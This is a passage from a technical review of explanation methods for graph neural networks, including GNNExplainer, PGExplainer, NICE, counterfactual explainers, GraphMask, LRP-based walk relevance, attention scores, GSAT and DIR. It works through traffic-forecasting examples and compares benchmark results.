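Ying and colleagues present GNNExplainer as suitable for any machine learning task on graphs, but the cross-entropy loss needs a class, and their experiments cover node and graph classification. For a forecast, the natural replacement is the squared error between the masked forecast and the original forecast f₀:

L(m) = (f(m) − f₀)² + α Σ m(e)

Cross-entropy rewards a mask for pushing the output as far as possible towards the predicted class, whereas squared error penalises overshooting the target value as much as falling short of it.

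Many masks, including the full one, reproduce the forecast of 0.80 exactly. The smallest is (2/3, 1, 0). B keeps its full weight because it contributes the most per unit of mask, so only 0.20 of A's 0.30 is needed. C gets zero because it lowers the forecast, and the mask therefore hides C's effect. A's score doesn't measure its influence either. It is below 1 only because a third of A's contribution had been offsetting C's, and that third is unnecessary once C is removed.

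| Loss, with fixed coefficients | A | B | C | Output f(m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, α = 0.005 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Squared error, smallest exact mask | 0.67 | 1 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Squared error, α = 0.005 | 0.64 | 1 | 0 | 0.79 |
| Either loss, α = 0.15 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.60 |

An entropy penalty would change the exact solution because it pushes A's mask value of 2/3 towards 0 or 1. With β at 1 and all mask values starting at 0.5, the search ends near (1, 1, 0), and the masked forecast is 0.90.

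The sign rule of He and colleagues no longer holds in general. The slope of the squared error is 2(f(m) − f₀) · ∂f/∂m(e), so its sign also depends on whether the masked forecast is currently too high or too low. For an above-average forecast, a half-open mask usually gives too low a value, so the search keeps edges that raise the forecast, while for a below-average forecast it keeps edges that lower it. If two neighbours contribute 0.60 and −0.60, the forecast is exactly average, so an empty mask reproduces it and the explanation contains no edges, even though both neighbours strongly influence the forecast.

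The mask also depends on the zero point and units of the data. If the network worked with raw speeds, the contributions would be 39, 24 and 5 km/h, and only the full mask would reproduce the forecast of 68 km/h. C would then score 1 instead of 0. Even if the messages stay standardised, the units of the error affect its balance with the penalty. With the error in standardised units, A drops out once α reaches 0.12. One standard deviation is 10 km/h, so measuring the error in km/h makes the squared error 100 times larger, and A stays in until α reaches 12. An α of 0.005 copied from a classification paper could therefore be a noticeable penalty for one forecaster and a negligible one for another.

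For forecasts, the equivalent of reversing the target class is to run two searches, one for the mask that raises the forecast most and one for the mask that lowers it most. For the three sensors, these masks are (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and the second reveals C.

### One network that scores every edge

GNNExplainer learns a new mask for each prediction, so its masks don't directly show what the network does in general. In a separate step, Ying and colleagues choose a reference node close to the average of its class, align the explanations of other nodes with the reference node's, and take the median as a prototype for the class. The alignment is difficult when neighbourhoods differ a lot.

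PGExplainer (2020) learns a general rule for producing masks by training one small network, the mask predictor, on the edges of all the training graphs. According to the survey by Yuan and colleagues, PGExplainer joins the GNN's vectors for each edge's two end nodes and passes them to the predictor, which returns the probability of keeping the edge. It then samples a mask from these probabilities, runs the GNN on the masked graph and trains the predictor to preserve the GNN's original predictions, with the same mutual-information objective as GNNExplainer.

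Sampling a plain yes or no would block the gradient, so PGExplainer uses a smooth approximation. In a common version, the predictor gives an edge a score s, and the sampled mask value is

m = σ( (s + log(u / (1 − u))) / τ )

Here u is a random number between 0 and 1, and τ is a setting called the temperature. When τ is small, nearly every sample is close to 0 or 1. For example, an edge with a score of 2 gets a value near 1 in about 88% of samples. The formula is smooth in s, so backpropagation can still adjust the predictor.

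After training, explaining a new graph takes a single pass through the predictor, which suits a forecaster that issues new predictions every few minutes. However, the predictor takes the vectors of an edge's end nodes as input, but not the edge's weight. In a weighted graph, if two neighbours of V had identical vectors, the edges joining them to V would get identical scores, even if their weights were 0.6 and 0.1. An obvious fix would be to add the weight as an input.

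In *Machines and Mathematical Mutations*, He, Jenne and colleagues (2025) applied PGExplainer to a problem in pure mathematics. They trained a four-layer GNN on about 70,000 quivers, which are directed graphs that may have several parallel arrows, to predict which of six types a quiver belongs to. The network was 99.2% accurate on quivers larger than any in training. They then trained PGExplainer on 1,000 of the training quivers. For type D, its masks tended to highlight the structural patterns that mathematicians had already used to characterise the type. For a related type, they used explanation tools and the network's internal vectors to find a characterisation, which they then proved. They later learned that an equivalent theorem had appeared in 2011.

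They acknowledge that PGExplainer has had mixed results in comparisons. Their proof doesn't depend on the mask, so a misleading mask would have wasted some time but could not have produced a false theorem. A traffic controller who acts on an explanation has no such proof to guard against error.

### Half an edge is new evidence

Networks normally train on graphs with intact edges, but a soft mask makes them process edges at, for example, 0.3 or 0.7 of their strength. Yuan and colleagues call this the "introduced evidence" problem. Any mask value other than 0 or 1 may add new meaning or noise to the input, which then affects the output along with the missing information.

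The three-sensor mask (2/3, 1, 0) has this effect. Multiplying A's message by 2/3 is the same as changing A's reading from 0.5 to 0.33, or from 65 to about 63 km/h, so the mask reproduces the forecast partly by altering the data. If a user applies a threshold of 0.5 and keeps A and B as whole edges, the forecast is 0.90. The search never tested this subgraph, so a user should at least run the network on the final explanation and report the result.

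According to Yuan and colleagues, GNNExplainer's entropy penalty reduces the problem but does not remove it, while PGExplainer's nearly binary samples largely remove it. GraphMask, described in the next section, also samples nearly binary masks and replaces each dropped message with a learned vector.

Even a binary mask makes messages smaller overall, as Luo, Yin and colleagues (2026) point out in *NICE*, because a mask value of ρ multiplies a message's squared length by ρ². If half of the total squared length in a layer belongs to edges with a mask value of 0.5, the layer loses 37.5% of it. Later layers then receive inputs on an unusual scale. To rule out badly chosen edges as the cause, Luo and colleagues built masks from the annotated correct explanations of a benchmark. These masks still shifted the network's internal vectors away from those of the original graph, and the gap in message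 size persisted or widened from layer to layer.

Their alternative is to corrupt a message instead of shrinking it:

m̃ = √ρ · m + √(1 − ρ) · ε

Here m is the original message and ε is a vector of the same length in a random direction. The message is intact at ρ = 1 and pure noise at ρ = 0. On average, m̃ has the same squared length as m, because the random directions cancel out. The method, NICE, searches for small values of ρ that keep the probability of the original class high and stable across 16 noise samples. It then scores the edges with integrated gradients along the path from pure noise to the values it found.

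GNNExplainer had already replaced node features with random values drawn from the data, because an important feature can have a value close to zero. However, it still scales edges towards zero.

Luo and colleagues tested NICE with a GIN on eight graph classification tasks, mostly about molecules. On every task, NICE ranked the annotated edges best, and PGExplainer ranked them better than GNNExplainer did. Compared with masking, noise reduced the shift in internal vectors by 71% and the loss of prediction quality by 79%.

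These reductions do not show that noise gives better explanations. On a task about the largest ring in a molecule, only masking distinguished the correct explanation from a random one. Prediction quality fell by 0.36 when the mask kept the correct edges and by 0.48 when it kept random ones. Under noise, it fell by 0.14 and 0.13. Noise may disturb the network less partly because it removes less of what the network uses, such as the number and size of the messages that reach a node.

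In the three-sensor forecaster, using noise instead of suppressing messages would change little on average. Each message is a single number, so a random vector of the same magnitude is either the original value or its negative. If B's message is pure noise, the forecast is 0.80 or −0.40. The mean is 0.20, the same as the forecast with B's message suppressed. The two approaches would differ in a deep forecaster, but Luo and colleagues tested only classifiers.

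### Masks that change the prediction

The methods described so far look for edges that are enough to preserve a prediction. A counterfactual explainer looks for the smallest edit to the graph that changes the prediction. CF-GNNExplainer does this by searching for a few edges to remove. CF² balances the two goals by seeking an explanation that preserves the prediction on its own and changes it when removed from the graph. Newer methods can also add edges.

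Applying both kinds of search to the alarm models gives information that gradients, integrated gradients and Shapley values all missed.

| Smallest number of edges | Either is enough | Both are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| To keep the alarm on | 1 | 2 |
| To remove so that it goes off | 2 | 1 |

A user who sees both numbers can tell redundancy from mutual dependence, and so knows whether losing one sensor would disable the alarm.

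The smallest edit is hard to find in practice. *A Comparative Study of Counterfactual Explainers for Graph Neural Networks* (Villia, Gouidis and Trahanias, 2026) compared six methods on seven graph classification and four node classification datasets. It also included an exhaustive search over up to two removals and two additions per graph. The table gives the share of predictions each method changed and the average number of edits, for molecules with about 25 edges and tweets with about 20.

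| Method | Molecules: changed | Edits | Tweets: changed | Edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CF² (removal only) | 22% | 2.1 | 1% | 1.6 |
| RSGG-CE | 34% | 4.7 | 38% | 7.9 |
| GIST | 38% | 28.0 | 79% | 32.4 |
| D4Explainer | 90% | 10.5 | 82% | 8.2 |
| GCFExplainer | 100% | 16.8 | 100% | 18.3 |
| Exhaustive search | 65% | 1.6 | 44% | 1.4 |

No method does well on everything. GIST makes more edits than the average graph has edges, so its edits explain very little. D4Explainer is more successful, but it took about 13 hours to train on the tweets. The exhaustive search is slow and often ran out of time, yet it changed more predictions than CF² and RSGG-CE on both datasets, with fewer edits. For a small neighbourhood, trying all the small edits may be the better option.

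Villia and colleagues also measured how many edits touched the pattern that determines the correct class in synthetic graphs. They interpret low values as a failure to find the important region, which seems too harsh. On one dataset, the exhaustive search needed only one edit per graph, and about 40% of these edits lay outside the pattern. These edits still changed the prediction, so the network evidently responds to edges that are irrelevant to the true class. An explainer that reports such edges is faithful to the network, and the error is in what the network learned.

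Node classification is closer to forecasting for a single sensor, and CF-GNNExplainer, which only removes edges, did well on it. It changed every prediction on three of the four datasets by removing an average of 1.1 to 2.7 edges. On the fourth, whose patterns are cycles attached to a tree, it succeeded for only 39% of the nodes. It sometimes removed more edges than necessary. On the Cora citation network, for example, most smaller subsets of its removals would also have changed the prediction.

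A forecast has no class to switch, so the user must first decide how large a change counts. With fixed coefficients, removing B is enough to lower the three-sensor forecast by 0.5, but a drop of 0.7 requires removing both A and B. The threshold should come from the decision the forecast supports. For example, it could be the speed at which a control room would reroute traffic. Methods that add edges could also explore links that a distance cut-off left out of the road graph, which ordinary edge scores cannot do. Villia and colleagues did not include graphs that change over time, so their results do not show how well any of these methods would work on a traffic forecaster.

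## Following messages through the layers

Most of the methods described so far give each link one score, but a network with several layers sends a different message along the link in each layer. A single score merges these messages, so it cannot show where the information came from or which way it travelled.

### Two routes to one sensor

Suppose a two-layer linear network makes a forecast for sensor V, and sensor S can reach V through P or Q. The edge weights are 0.5 and 0.4 on the route through P, and 0.9 and 0.1 on the route through Q. S has a standardised reading of 1, and the other sensors are at zero. The network multiplies the weights along each route, so the route through P contributes 0.20 to the forecast and the route through Q contributes 0.09. The edge with the largest weight, from S to Q, is therefore on the route that contributes less.

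The plain edge gradient is no better. An edge's gradient is the product of the other factors on its route, so the edge from Q to V gets 0.9, the highest of the four. Multiplying each gradient by the edge's weight solves the problem here, because both edges on a route then get the route's contribution.

That no longer works when one link carries two messages that matter. Suppose P's own reading is −1 and V has a self-loop with a weight of 0.5. In the first layer, P sends V a message of −0.40, and the self-loop carries half of it through the second layer. In the second layer, P passes on the 0.20 from S. The table shows how much each message contributes to the forecast.

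| Link | Message in layer 1 | Message in layer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| S to P | 0.20 | |
| S to Q | 0.09 | |
| P to V | −0.20 | 0.20 |
| Q to V | 0 | 0.09 |
| V to itself | 0 | −0.20 |
| Total | 0.09 | 0.09 |

Removing the link from P to V in both layers leaves the forecast at 0.09, so occlusion gives the link a score of zero. The link's gradient is also zero, yet each of its two messages changes the forecast by more than twice the forecast's size.

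### Scoring each layer separately

The remedy is to put a separate gate on every message in the computation graph. He and colleagues show that in a linear network, the gradient for such a gate equals

C(i→j, layer k) = ∂f/∂h(j, k) · ∂h(j, k)/∂h(i, k−1) · h(i, k−1)

The last factor is the sender's state, which includes everything that has reached the sender so far. The middle factor describes how this state enters the receiver's state, and the first covers every route from the receiver to the output. The scores in any one layer add up to the forecast, as they do in both columns of the table.

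He and colleagues also prove that these layerwise gradients equal layerwise occlusion in a linear network. The output depends linearly on each message, so the slope at full strength equals the effect of removing that message. The equality can fail for whole links, even in a linear network. Suppose P's reading is zero again and V's reading is 1. V's reading passes through the self-loop twice and contributes 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 to the forecast. Removing the self-loop therefore lowers the forecast by 0.25, but the self-loop's gradient times its weight is 0.5, because the weight is squared in the output.

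One backward pass gives all the layerwise gradients, whereas occlusion needs a new prediction for every message in every layer. The scores also add up when a user removes several messages from the same layer, but not when the messages come from different layers. For example, removing both S's message to P and P's second message to V changes the forecast by 0.20, not 0.40, because they belong to the same route.

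With ReLU functions, the equality holds only if every unit is active independently and with the same probability, so that the network behaves linearly on average. Trained networks are unlikely to satisfy this, since units that respond to the same pattern switch on together. He and colleagues nevertheless found that layerwise gradients and occlusion were very similar in all four layers of a nonlinear network trained on a synthetic task.

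### GraphMask

GraphMask, which *Interpreting Graph Neural Networks for NLP With Differentiable Edge Masking* introduced, learns which messages a network can do without. It replaces each message m with

m̃ = z · m + (1 − z) · b

The gate z is close to 0 or 1, and b is a vector that GraphMask learns for each layer. A network may need a message only to keep the number of messages correct, for example when it normalises a sum. Replacing a message with b removes its content but keeps that number the same, so a dropped message still indicates that a neighbour exists.

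GraphMask looks for the smallest number of open gates that keeps the output within a tolerance β of the original. It turns this constraint into a single objective with a multiplier λ:

max over λ, min over gates and replacements: (number of open gates) + λ · (D − β)

D measures the difference between the original and masked outputs, and training raises λ while D exceeds the tolerance β. For a speed forecaster, a user could set β in km/h, which is easier to justify than GNNExplainer's penalty per edge.

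GraphMask trains a small network on many examples to predict each gate from the sender's state, the receiver's state and the message, without access to later layers or the final prediction. This is meant to avoid what the paper calls hindsight bias, in which a search for one prediction finds a small subgraph that happens to give the right answer but doesn't reflect how the GNN reached it.

A synthetic task shows the effect. A node is joined to 6 to 12 neighbours by coloured edges, and a one-layer network predicts whether one given colour is more common than another, which requires counting all the edges of both colours. The table shows what share of the edges each method selected had these two colours (precision), and what share of all the edges with these colours it selected (recall).

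| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Search for the largest removable set | 100% | 16.7% |
| GNNExplainer | 100% | 16.8% |
| GraphMask, gates fitted to each example | 96.7% | 26.2% |
| Integrated gradients | 88.3% | 93.5% |
| GraphMask, shared gate network | 98.8% | 100% |

If the answer is "more black than blue", a single black edge is enough to reproduce it, and GNNExplainer kept only that edge. This explanation is sufficient, but it does a poor job of showing what the network used, which is what the task scores.

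The shared gate network should also help when messages cancel each other. In the two-route example, dropping both of P's messages to V leaves the forecast unchanged, so a search on this one forecast would remove them. The shared gate for P's first message does not receive S's reading, so it cannot predict that the second message will cancel the first.

On a real question-answering model with three graph layers, GraphMask kept 27% of the messages and accuracy fell by only 0.4 percentage points. The nodes were mentions of people, places and other entities in a set of documents. Just over half of the kept messages were in the bottom layer. Many of these travelled along edges that join mentions with no other connection, and GraphMask dropped every message on edges of this type in the two later layers. A single score per edge would have hidden this difference between layers. The kept messages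 also became more focused on the question, as the share on paths from mentions of the entity in the question rose from 11.8% in the bottom layer to 73.8% in the top one.

Other methods place the importance in different layers. GNNExplainer assigned only 4.3% of its score to the bottom layer and integrated gradients assigned 11.3%, while gates fitted to each example kept almost nothing there. Yet removing the bottom layer lowered accuracy by 26 percentage points, compared with 7 for the top layer. This test removes whole layers, so it doesn't confirm individual gates, but it contradicts any method that rates the bottom layer as unimportant.

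A training step takes at most twice as long as one for the original model. After training, explaining a new prediction takes one ordinary run to collect the states and messages, and a second run with the gates in place.

### The relevance of a whole walk

GraphMask indicates which messages matter in each layer, but a user still has to join them into routes. GNN-LRP, by Schnake and colleagues, scores whole routes, which it calls walks. A walk is a sequence with one node for each layer, and a node may appear more than once. In the two-route example, three walks contribute: S→P→V (0.20), S→Q→V (0.09) and P→V→V (−0.20).

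Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the output and divides it among the inputs of the last layer in proportion to what each one contributed. It repeats the division layer by layer until it reaches the data. Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Higher-order Subgraph Attribution via Message Passing*, give the rule for a GCN. If every state is a single number, the share that passes from node v back to its neighbour u is

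share(u, v) = c(u,v) · h(u) · w⁺ / (the same product, summed over all inputs of v)

Here w is the layer's trained weight and w⁺ = w + γ · max(0, w). The relevance of a walk is the output multiplied by all the shares along it. When the states are vectors, each share becomes a matrix, and the relevance of a walk includes every combination of units within its nodes.

Raising γ reduces the effect of large contributions that cancel. Suppose two inputs with positive states contribute 3 and −2 to a unit. With γ at 0, their shares are 3 and −2, so the two routes get large opposing scores. With γ at 1, the positive contribution doubles before the division, and the shares become 1.5 and −0.5. This makes the scores more stable, but they no longer measure the effect of removing a message.

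The scores can also depend on the network's implementation. *Interpreting Graph Neural Networks for NLP With Differentiable Edge Masking* gives an example in which two networks produce the same output for every input, but LRP assigns different relevance to the same edge. This is a serious objection for a user who wants to know what the model would do under other inputs. It matters less for a user tracing the computation inside one fixed network, where the internal steps are part of what needs explaining.

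The main practical difficulty is the number of walks. If each sensor has four incoming edges, including its self-loop, a chain of twelve graph convolutions has 4¹² (about 17 million) walks ending at each sensor. A recurrent forecaster like DCRNN reaches this depth with twelve past readings.

Xiong and colleagues compute the total relevance of a subgraph without listing its walks. At each step backwards, their algorithm adds up the relevance that reaches each node from nodes inside the subgraph, then passes on the sum. The result equals the sum over all walks that stay inside the subgraph, and the amount of computation grows linearly with depth. On a molecule, this shows the joint contribution of a nitro group and the neighbouring carbon ring, which separate atom scores miss. However, positive and negative relevance can cancel in the total. In the two-route example, the subgraph of S, P and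 V gets 0.20 − 0.20 = 0.

FlowX (2022) also scores routes, which it calls message flows, but it uses Shapley values instead of LRP, with the flows as the players. The exact calculation is even harder than for edges, because the number of flows grows exponentially with depth. FlowX therefore estimates the values from samples, then trains the scores further so that the top flows are either necessary or sufficient for the prediction. The trained scores are no longer plain Shapley values, so a user needs to know which goal they were trained for. The effect of one flow is also hard to isolate, because flows share messages. Removing P's second message to V, for example, would interrupt every flow that includes it.

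### Searching for the best path

A user who only wants the most relevant walk doesn't need to score them all. *Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (Xiong, Schnake and colleagues, 2023) adapts an algorithm for finding the most probable sequence of states in a Markov chain. The search goes through the layers and keeps only the best continuation from each point. For walks between individual units, it is exact and takes polynomial time. For walks between nodes it is approximate, because the relevance of such a walk is a sum over many unit-level walks, and the walk with the highest total need not be made up of the highest-scoring parts. The approximation, AMP-ave, averages over the units of each node.

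He and colleagues propose a search that avoids the averaging. The computation graph has no cycles, so a standard longest-path algorithm applies. The search moves backwards from the output and stores, for each node in each layer, the best continuation to the output and the full product of gradients along it. It combines the units into a single score only when it compares paths. The running time is linear in the number of layers and in the number of nodes and edges.

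He and colleagues tested it on random graphs of 1,000 nodes, 50 of them infected. A four-layer network predicted how many steps each node was from the nearest infected one, with perfect accuracy on the test graph. They explained only nodes within four steps of an infection and with a single shortest path to it. Their search recovered 99.07% of these paths exactly, compared with 91.12% for AMP-ave. Both methods took about eight seconds on average.

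They call the search exact. The score it computes for a given path is exact, but the search can miss the highest-scoring path. Suppose that P's state has two components, and that one route from P to V uses only the first and another only the second. Two sensors each add 0.5 to the first component, and a third adds 0.9 to the second. The search compares the routes on P's whole state, so it keeps the first, with a total of 1.0, and discards the second, with 0.9. It can then find only paths that score 0.5, although the third sensor's path scores 0.9. Such cases may be rare. In the infection graphs, each node had about four incoming edges, so four layers give only a few hundred walks per node. Scoring all of them would have shown how often the search misses the best one.

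### Relevance through stored memories

Some temporal networks process a stream of events rather than regular readings. Each event, such as a contact between two people, joins two nodes at a certain time. The network stores a vector, called a memory, for every node. An event produces a message for each of its two nodes, based on both nodes' memories and the event's features, and a GRU uses the message to update that node's memory. At prediction time, the final layers take the current memories and the recent graph as input.

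Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2026) point out that existing explainers for these networks examine only the final layers, so they miss any event whose effect is stored only in a node's memory. If A infects B on Monday and B infects C on Friday, C's memory holds information about Monday's contact only through the message from B.

Their method applies LRP to the whole network, including every memory update. An event's relevance is the total relevance of all walks that pass through either of its two messages, plus the relevance that reaches its features directly from the final layers. They also define the joint relevance of several events, which counts only walks that pass through a message from each event.

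The tests used three datasets. In the first, a disease spreads through 500 people, with a probability of 0.1 per contact if both wear masks and 0.9 otherwise. The score is the share of cases in which the method's top-ranked events include a complete true infection chain. The second contains artificial social networks in which a group of attackers forms a small house-shaped pattern within seven time steps, and the score is precision. The third contains 468,558 real political events from 2018, and the network predicts the type of the next event between two parties. The correct explanations are not known for this dataset, so the scores are the drop in the predicted probability after removing the top events and the probability with only those events left. All scores are averages over different numbers of top events, and higher is better.

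| Method | Infection chains | Attackers | Political events, top removed | Political events, top kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full event relevance | 0.844 | 0.874 | 0.098 | 0.173 |
| LRP to event features only | 0.563 | 0.726 | 0.092 | 0.170 |
| LRP in final layers only | 0.104 | | 0.090 | 0.174 |
| Gradient times input, on messages | 0.183 | 0.180 | 0.023 | 0.183 |
| Gradient times input, on features | 0.125 | 0.290 | 0.003 | 0.198 |
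| Occlusion | 0.352 | 0.714 | too slow | too slow |
| TGNNExplainer | 0.055 | 0.237 | −0.021 | 0.077 |

The infection results strongly support following the messages through the layers, since LRP applied only to the final layers found few complete chains. Occlusion did well on networks with one group of attackers but failed on those with several, because removing one group leaves the prediction unchanged. The same redundancy made it fail on the first alarm model.

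However, following the messages is not enough on its own. Gradient times input, applied to the same messages, scored only 0.183 on the infection data. Xiong and colleagues also adapted TGNNExplainer, which searches for a subgraph of important events, to take the memories into account, and its score fell to 0.021. Much of the improvement must therefore come from the LRP rule, for which they set γ to 0.1. Gradients through a long series of updates tend to fluctuate strongly, and a positive γ dampens contributions that cancel each other out.

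The advantage almost disappears on the real data. The full method scored 0.098 for removal, but LRP in the final layers alone scored 0.090. When only the top events remained, gradient times input was the best method, despite the paper's claim that event relevance "consistently outperforms" the alternatives. The test covered 50 correct predictions of a network that was right about a third of the time, so small differences are weak evidence that one method is better than another.

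Joint relevance helped when scoring events individually missed part of a chain. For one infected person, one of the three events in the true chain had a negative individual score, but the complete chain had the highest joint score of any set of three. Explaining one political event took about 20 minutes, compared with 5 minutes for gradient times input and an estimated 325 days for occlusion.

A traffic forecaster also stores past messages, in the recurrent state of each sensor, so the same approach could in principle trace a forecast back to a jam an hour earlier. The rule for gates would need attention first, because when a GRU multiplies a signal by a gate, the method passes all the relevance to the signal and none to the gate. In DCRNN, neighbouring sensors also influence the gates, so a neighbour that affects the forecast only through them would get a score of zero.

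## Explanations produced by the model itself

The explainers described so far are applied to a trained network. Some networks produce their own scores while making a prediction, either as attention weights or by selecting part of the graph and predicting from that part. These scores need no separate search and are part of the computation they are meant to explain. They can still mislead, as in the example below of a network that compares the numbers of red and blue nodes but presents a green node as its explanation.

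### Reading attention weights

In a GAT, the attention weight on an edge is the coefficient that multiplies the message. The argument for reading it as an edge score is that the network computes the weight for each input and uses it in the prediction. *Faithful and Accurate Self-Attention Attribution for Message Passing Neural Networks* (Shin, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes attention as a direct way to interpret a model without a separate explanation method.

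The case against treating attention as an explanation comes largely from research on language models. *Interpretable and Generalizable Graph Learning via Stochastic Attention Mechanism* (Miao, Liu and Li, 2022) cites evaluations by Jain and Wallace (2019) and by Serrano and Smith (2019), which found that the features that most influence a model's output do not necessarily get more attention. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in defence of attention. Shin and colleagues note that research on GNNs has had no comparable debate, and that most studies average the attention weights over the layers and use the result as a baseline.

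Some of the objections follow from the formula. The softmax normalises the weights over each node's neighbours, so a sensor that weights its neighbours equally gives each one 0.5 if it has two and 0.1 if it has ten. When all the edges in a road network are ranked by weight, the edges into sensors with few neighbours therefore tend to rank higher. The weights also sum to one even when none of the neighbours provides useful information.

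The attention weights also don't include the size of the message. In the three-sensor forecaster, weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 would rank A first, although B contributes more. If A's reading were exactly average, A would contribute nothing but could still have the largest weight.

Each edge also has more than one weight, because every head in every layer computes its own. If one head gives A a weight of 0.9 and a second gives it 0.1, the average is 0.5, but the next layer may use only the second head's output. Miao and colleagues consider it difficult to combine these weights to select the relevant part of the graph.

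### Attention along the whole route

Shin and colleagues blame the averaging rather than attention itself. Their method, GATT, finds every appearance of an edge in the computation graph of the target node. It multiplies the edge's attention weight there by all the later weights on the way to the target, then adds up the results. For an edge from node i to node j and a target v in a network with L layers, the score is

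s(i→j) = Σ over layers m of [A(L) · … · A(m+1)](v, j) · A(m)(j, i)

A(m) is the matrix of attention weights in layer m, and the product in square brackets covers all routes from j to v in the remaining layers. No layers remain after the last one, so an edge in that layer counts with its full weight if it ends at v.

The worked example is a two-layer GAT with one head, in which node 40 sends node 27 a message in each layer. The first message has a weight of 0.9 but then passes through node 27's self-loop, which has a weight of 0.25. The second arrives directly with a weight of 0.25. The edge therefore scores 0.9 × 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.475, whereas averaging its weights over the two layers gives 0.575. For edges farther away, the average can include weights that have no effect on the target. For instance, the last-layer weight on an edge into node 40 affects node 40's final state but not node 27's.

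GATT has no settings to tune and gives the same result every time. When Shin and colleagues scored edges for 10,000 nodes, it was up to 58 times faster than PGExplainer. They report that it is more faithful than the layer average on real datasets and identifies the correct edges more accurately. However, the layer average is a weak baseline, and outperforming it does not show that attention is better than a gradient.

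The formula also contains no messages, so it solves only one of the problems above. In the two-route network of the previous section, GATT gives the edge from S to P a score of 0.20 and the edge from S to Q a score of 0.09. These equal the contributions of the two routes when S's reading is 1. If S's reading is 0, both routes contribute nothing, but the scores stay the same as long as the weights do. A user who wants contributions would have to multiply by the states as well, which leads back to the layerwise gradients. (The section on traffic and electricity forecasts looks at attention measured in load forecasters.)

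### An extractor and a classifier

A self-explaining network makes the selection a separate step. An extractor e processes the whole graph and gives every node or edge a score between 0 and 1. A classifier g then receives only the selected part and makes the prediction:

f(G) = g(e(G))

Unlike a post-hoc mask, this selection is what the classifier was trained on, so the classifier should be able to handle it.

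Miao and colleagues argue that post-hoc explainers suffer because they work on a fixed network. If the network never learned to predict from subgraphs, it may predict poorly even on a good subgraph, which misleads the search. Training the explainer longer does not necessarily help. On a set of molecules, PGExplainer and GraphMask found good explanations in the first 5 to 10 passes through the data, then much worse ones as the loss kept falling. A user without annotated explanations would not know when to stop training.

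Training both parts together avoids the mismatch, but it produces a different network. Miao and colleagues can also fine-tune a trained network with an extractor. The explanations then apply to the fine-tuned version, which matters to anyone who has to explain forecasts the original network has already made.

### GSAT and the price of information

Miao and colleagues' Graph Stochastic Attention (GSAT) scores edges. As in PGExplainer, a small network turns the GNN's vectors for an edge's two end nodes into a probability p of keeping the edge. In each training pass, GSAT randomly keeps each edge with its probability p and drops it otherwise, using a smooth approximation like PGExplainer's. The same GNN, with a different last layer, then predicts the class from the remaining graph.

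The aim is a selection that says as much as possible about the class and as little as possible about the rest of the graph. Miao and colleagues express this as mutual information between the selection S, the class Y and the full graph G:

maximise I(S; Y) − β · I(S; G)

The second term is too hard to compute, so they replace it with an upper bound. The bound compares each edge's probability with a reference process that keeps every edge with the same probability r. The training loss becomes the usual cross-entropy plus β times

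Σ [ p · log(p/r) + (1 − p) · log((1 − p)/(1 − r)) ]

They set r to 0.7 by default and found that values from 0.5 to 0.9 generally worked well. With r at 0.7, the penalty for one edge is as follows.

| Probability p of keeping the edge | 0 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty | 1.20 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.36 |

An edge that doesn't matter for the class therefore settles near 0.7, where it is dropped in 30% of the training passes and cannot carry reliable information. If the classifier needs the edge every time, the improvement in cross-entropy outweighs the penalty for raising p towards 1. This differs from GNNExplainer's size penalty, which pushes every unnecessary edge towards 0. In GSAT, the penalty for always dropping an edge is more than three times the penalty for always keeping it. The method therefore doesn't assume that explanations are small, connected or all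 of the same size.

A score of 0.7 would suggest importance in most other methods, but in GSAT it marks an edge as uninformative, and only edges with scores close to 1 belong to the explanation. The classifier still receives most of the other edges in most training passes, so an explanation of only the top edges omits edges that the classifier could use. In a forecaster, squared error would presumably replace the cross-entropy, and a suitable β would then depend on the units of the forecast, as α does in a mask search.

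Both the penalty and the sampling help GSAT identify the correct edges. Miao and colleagues measured how well its scores ranked those edges in artificial graphs, on a scale where 100 is perfect and 50 is chance. In one version of the task, GSAT reached 79.8. It reached 66.0 without the penalty, and 59.6 when the probabilities served as fixed weights instead of being sampled. The researchers take the last result as a sign that ordinary attention, which also uses fixed weights, may not give good explanations.

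### DIR and the fixed share

In *Discovering Invariant Rationales for Graph Neural Networks*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2022) control the size of the selection directly. Their method, DIR, scores each edge by applying a sigmoid to the product of its end nodes' vectors, then keeps a fixed share of the edges, such as the top 40%.

DIR is meant to stop a network from learning shortcuts. If most house-shaped patterns in the training data are attached to trees, the network can recognise the class from the tree and ignore the house. DIR therefore combines the part selected from each training graph with the unselected remainders of other graphs. A second classifier makes a prediction from the remainder, and this prediction scales the one made from the selection. The loss is the average error over these combinations plus a multiple of the error's variance, so it favours selections that work equally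 well with any remainder. The trained network predicts from the selection alone.

The fixed share doesn't adjust to the size of the pattern that determines the class. If that pattern makes up 10% of the edges, three quarters of a 40% explanation must be filler. If it makes up 60%, a third of the pattern has to be left out. A traffic forecast that depends on one jammed link would get an explanation with as many edges as a forecast that depends on a whole district.

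Miao and colleagues compared the two methods on tasks with annotated explanations, using the same ranking score as above.

| Task | GSAT | DIR | Best post-hoc explainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| House or cycle in an artificial graph | 98.7 | 82.8 | 92.5 |
| Molecules that cause mutations | 99.6 | 64.4 | 62.2 |
| Handwritten digits as graphs | 83.4 | 32.4 | 73.1 |
| Artificial graphs, weak shortcut | 78.5 | 78.2 | 72.1 |
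| Artificial graphs, medium shortcut | 74.1 | 77.7 | 73.1 |
| Artificial graphs, strong shortcut | 72.0 | 49.1 | 72.3 |

DIR did worst on the digits, where the annotated regions vary in size, and ranked the correct parts lower than chance would. It was designed to handle shortcuts, and it almost matched GSAT when the shortcut was weak and beat it when the shortcut was medium, but fell far behind when the shortcut was strong. With the strong shortcut, GSAT did little better than post-hoc explainers, although fine-tuning a trained network raised its score from 72.0 to 83.6. On the digits, GSAT classified 96.2% of the graphs correctly, compared with 95.7% for an ordinary GIN, so producing explanations did not reduce accuracy.

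These scores measure agreement with the annotated pattern, not whether the network used it.

### A selection that encodes the answer

The selection may not be the basis of the prediction, even when the classifier receives nothing else. The extractor processes the whole graph first, so it can compute the answer and encode it in its choice of selection.

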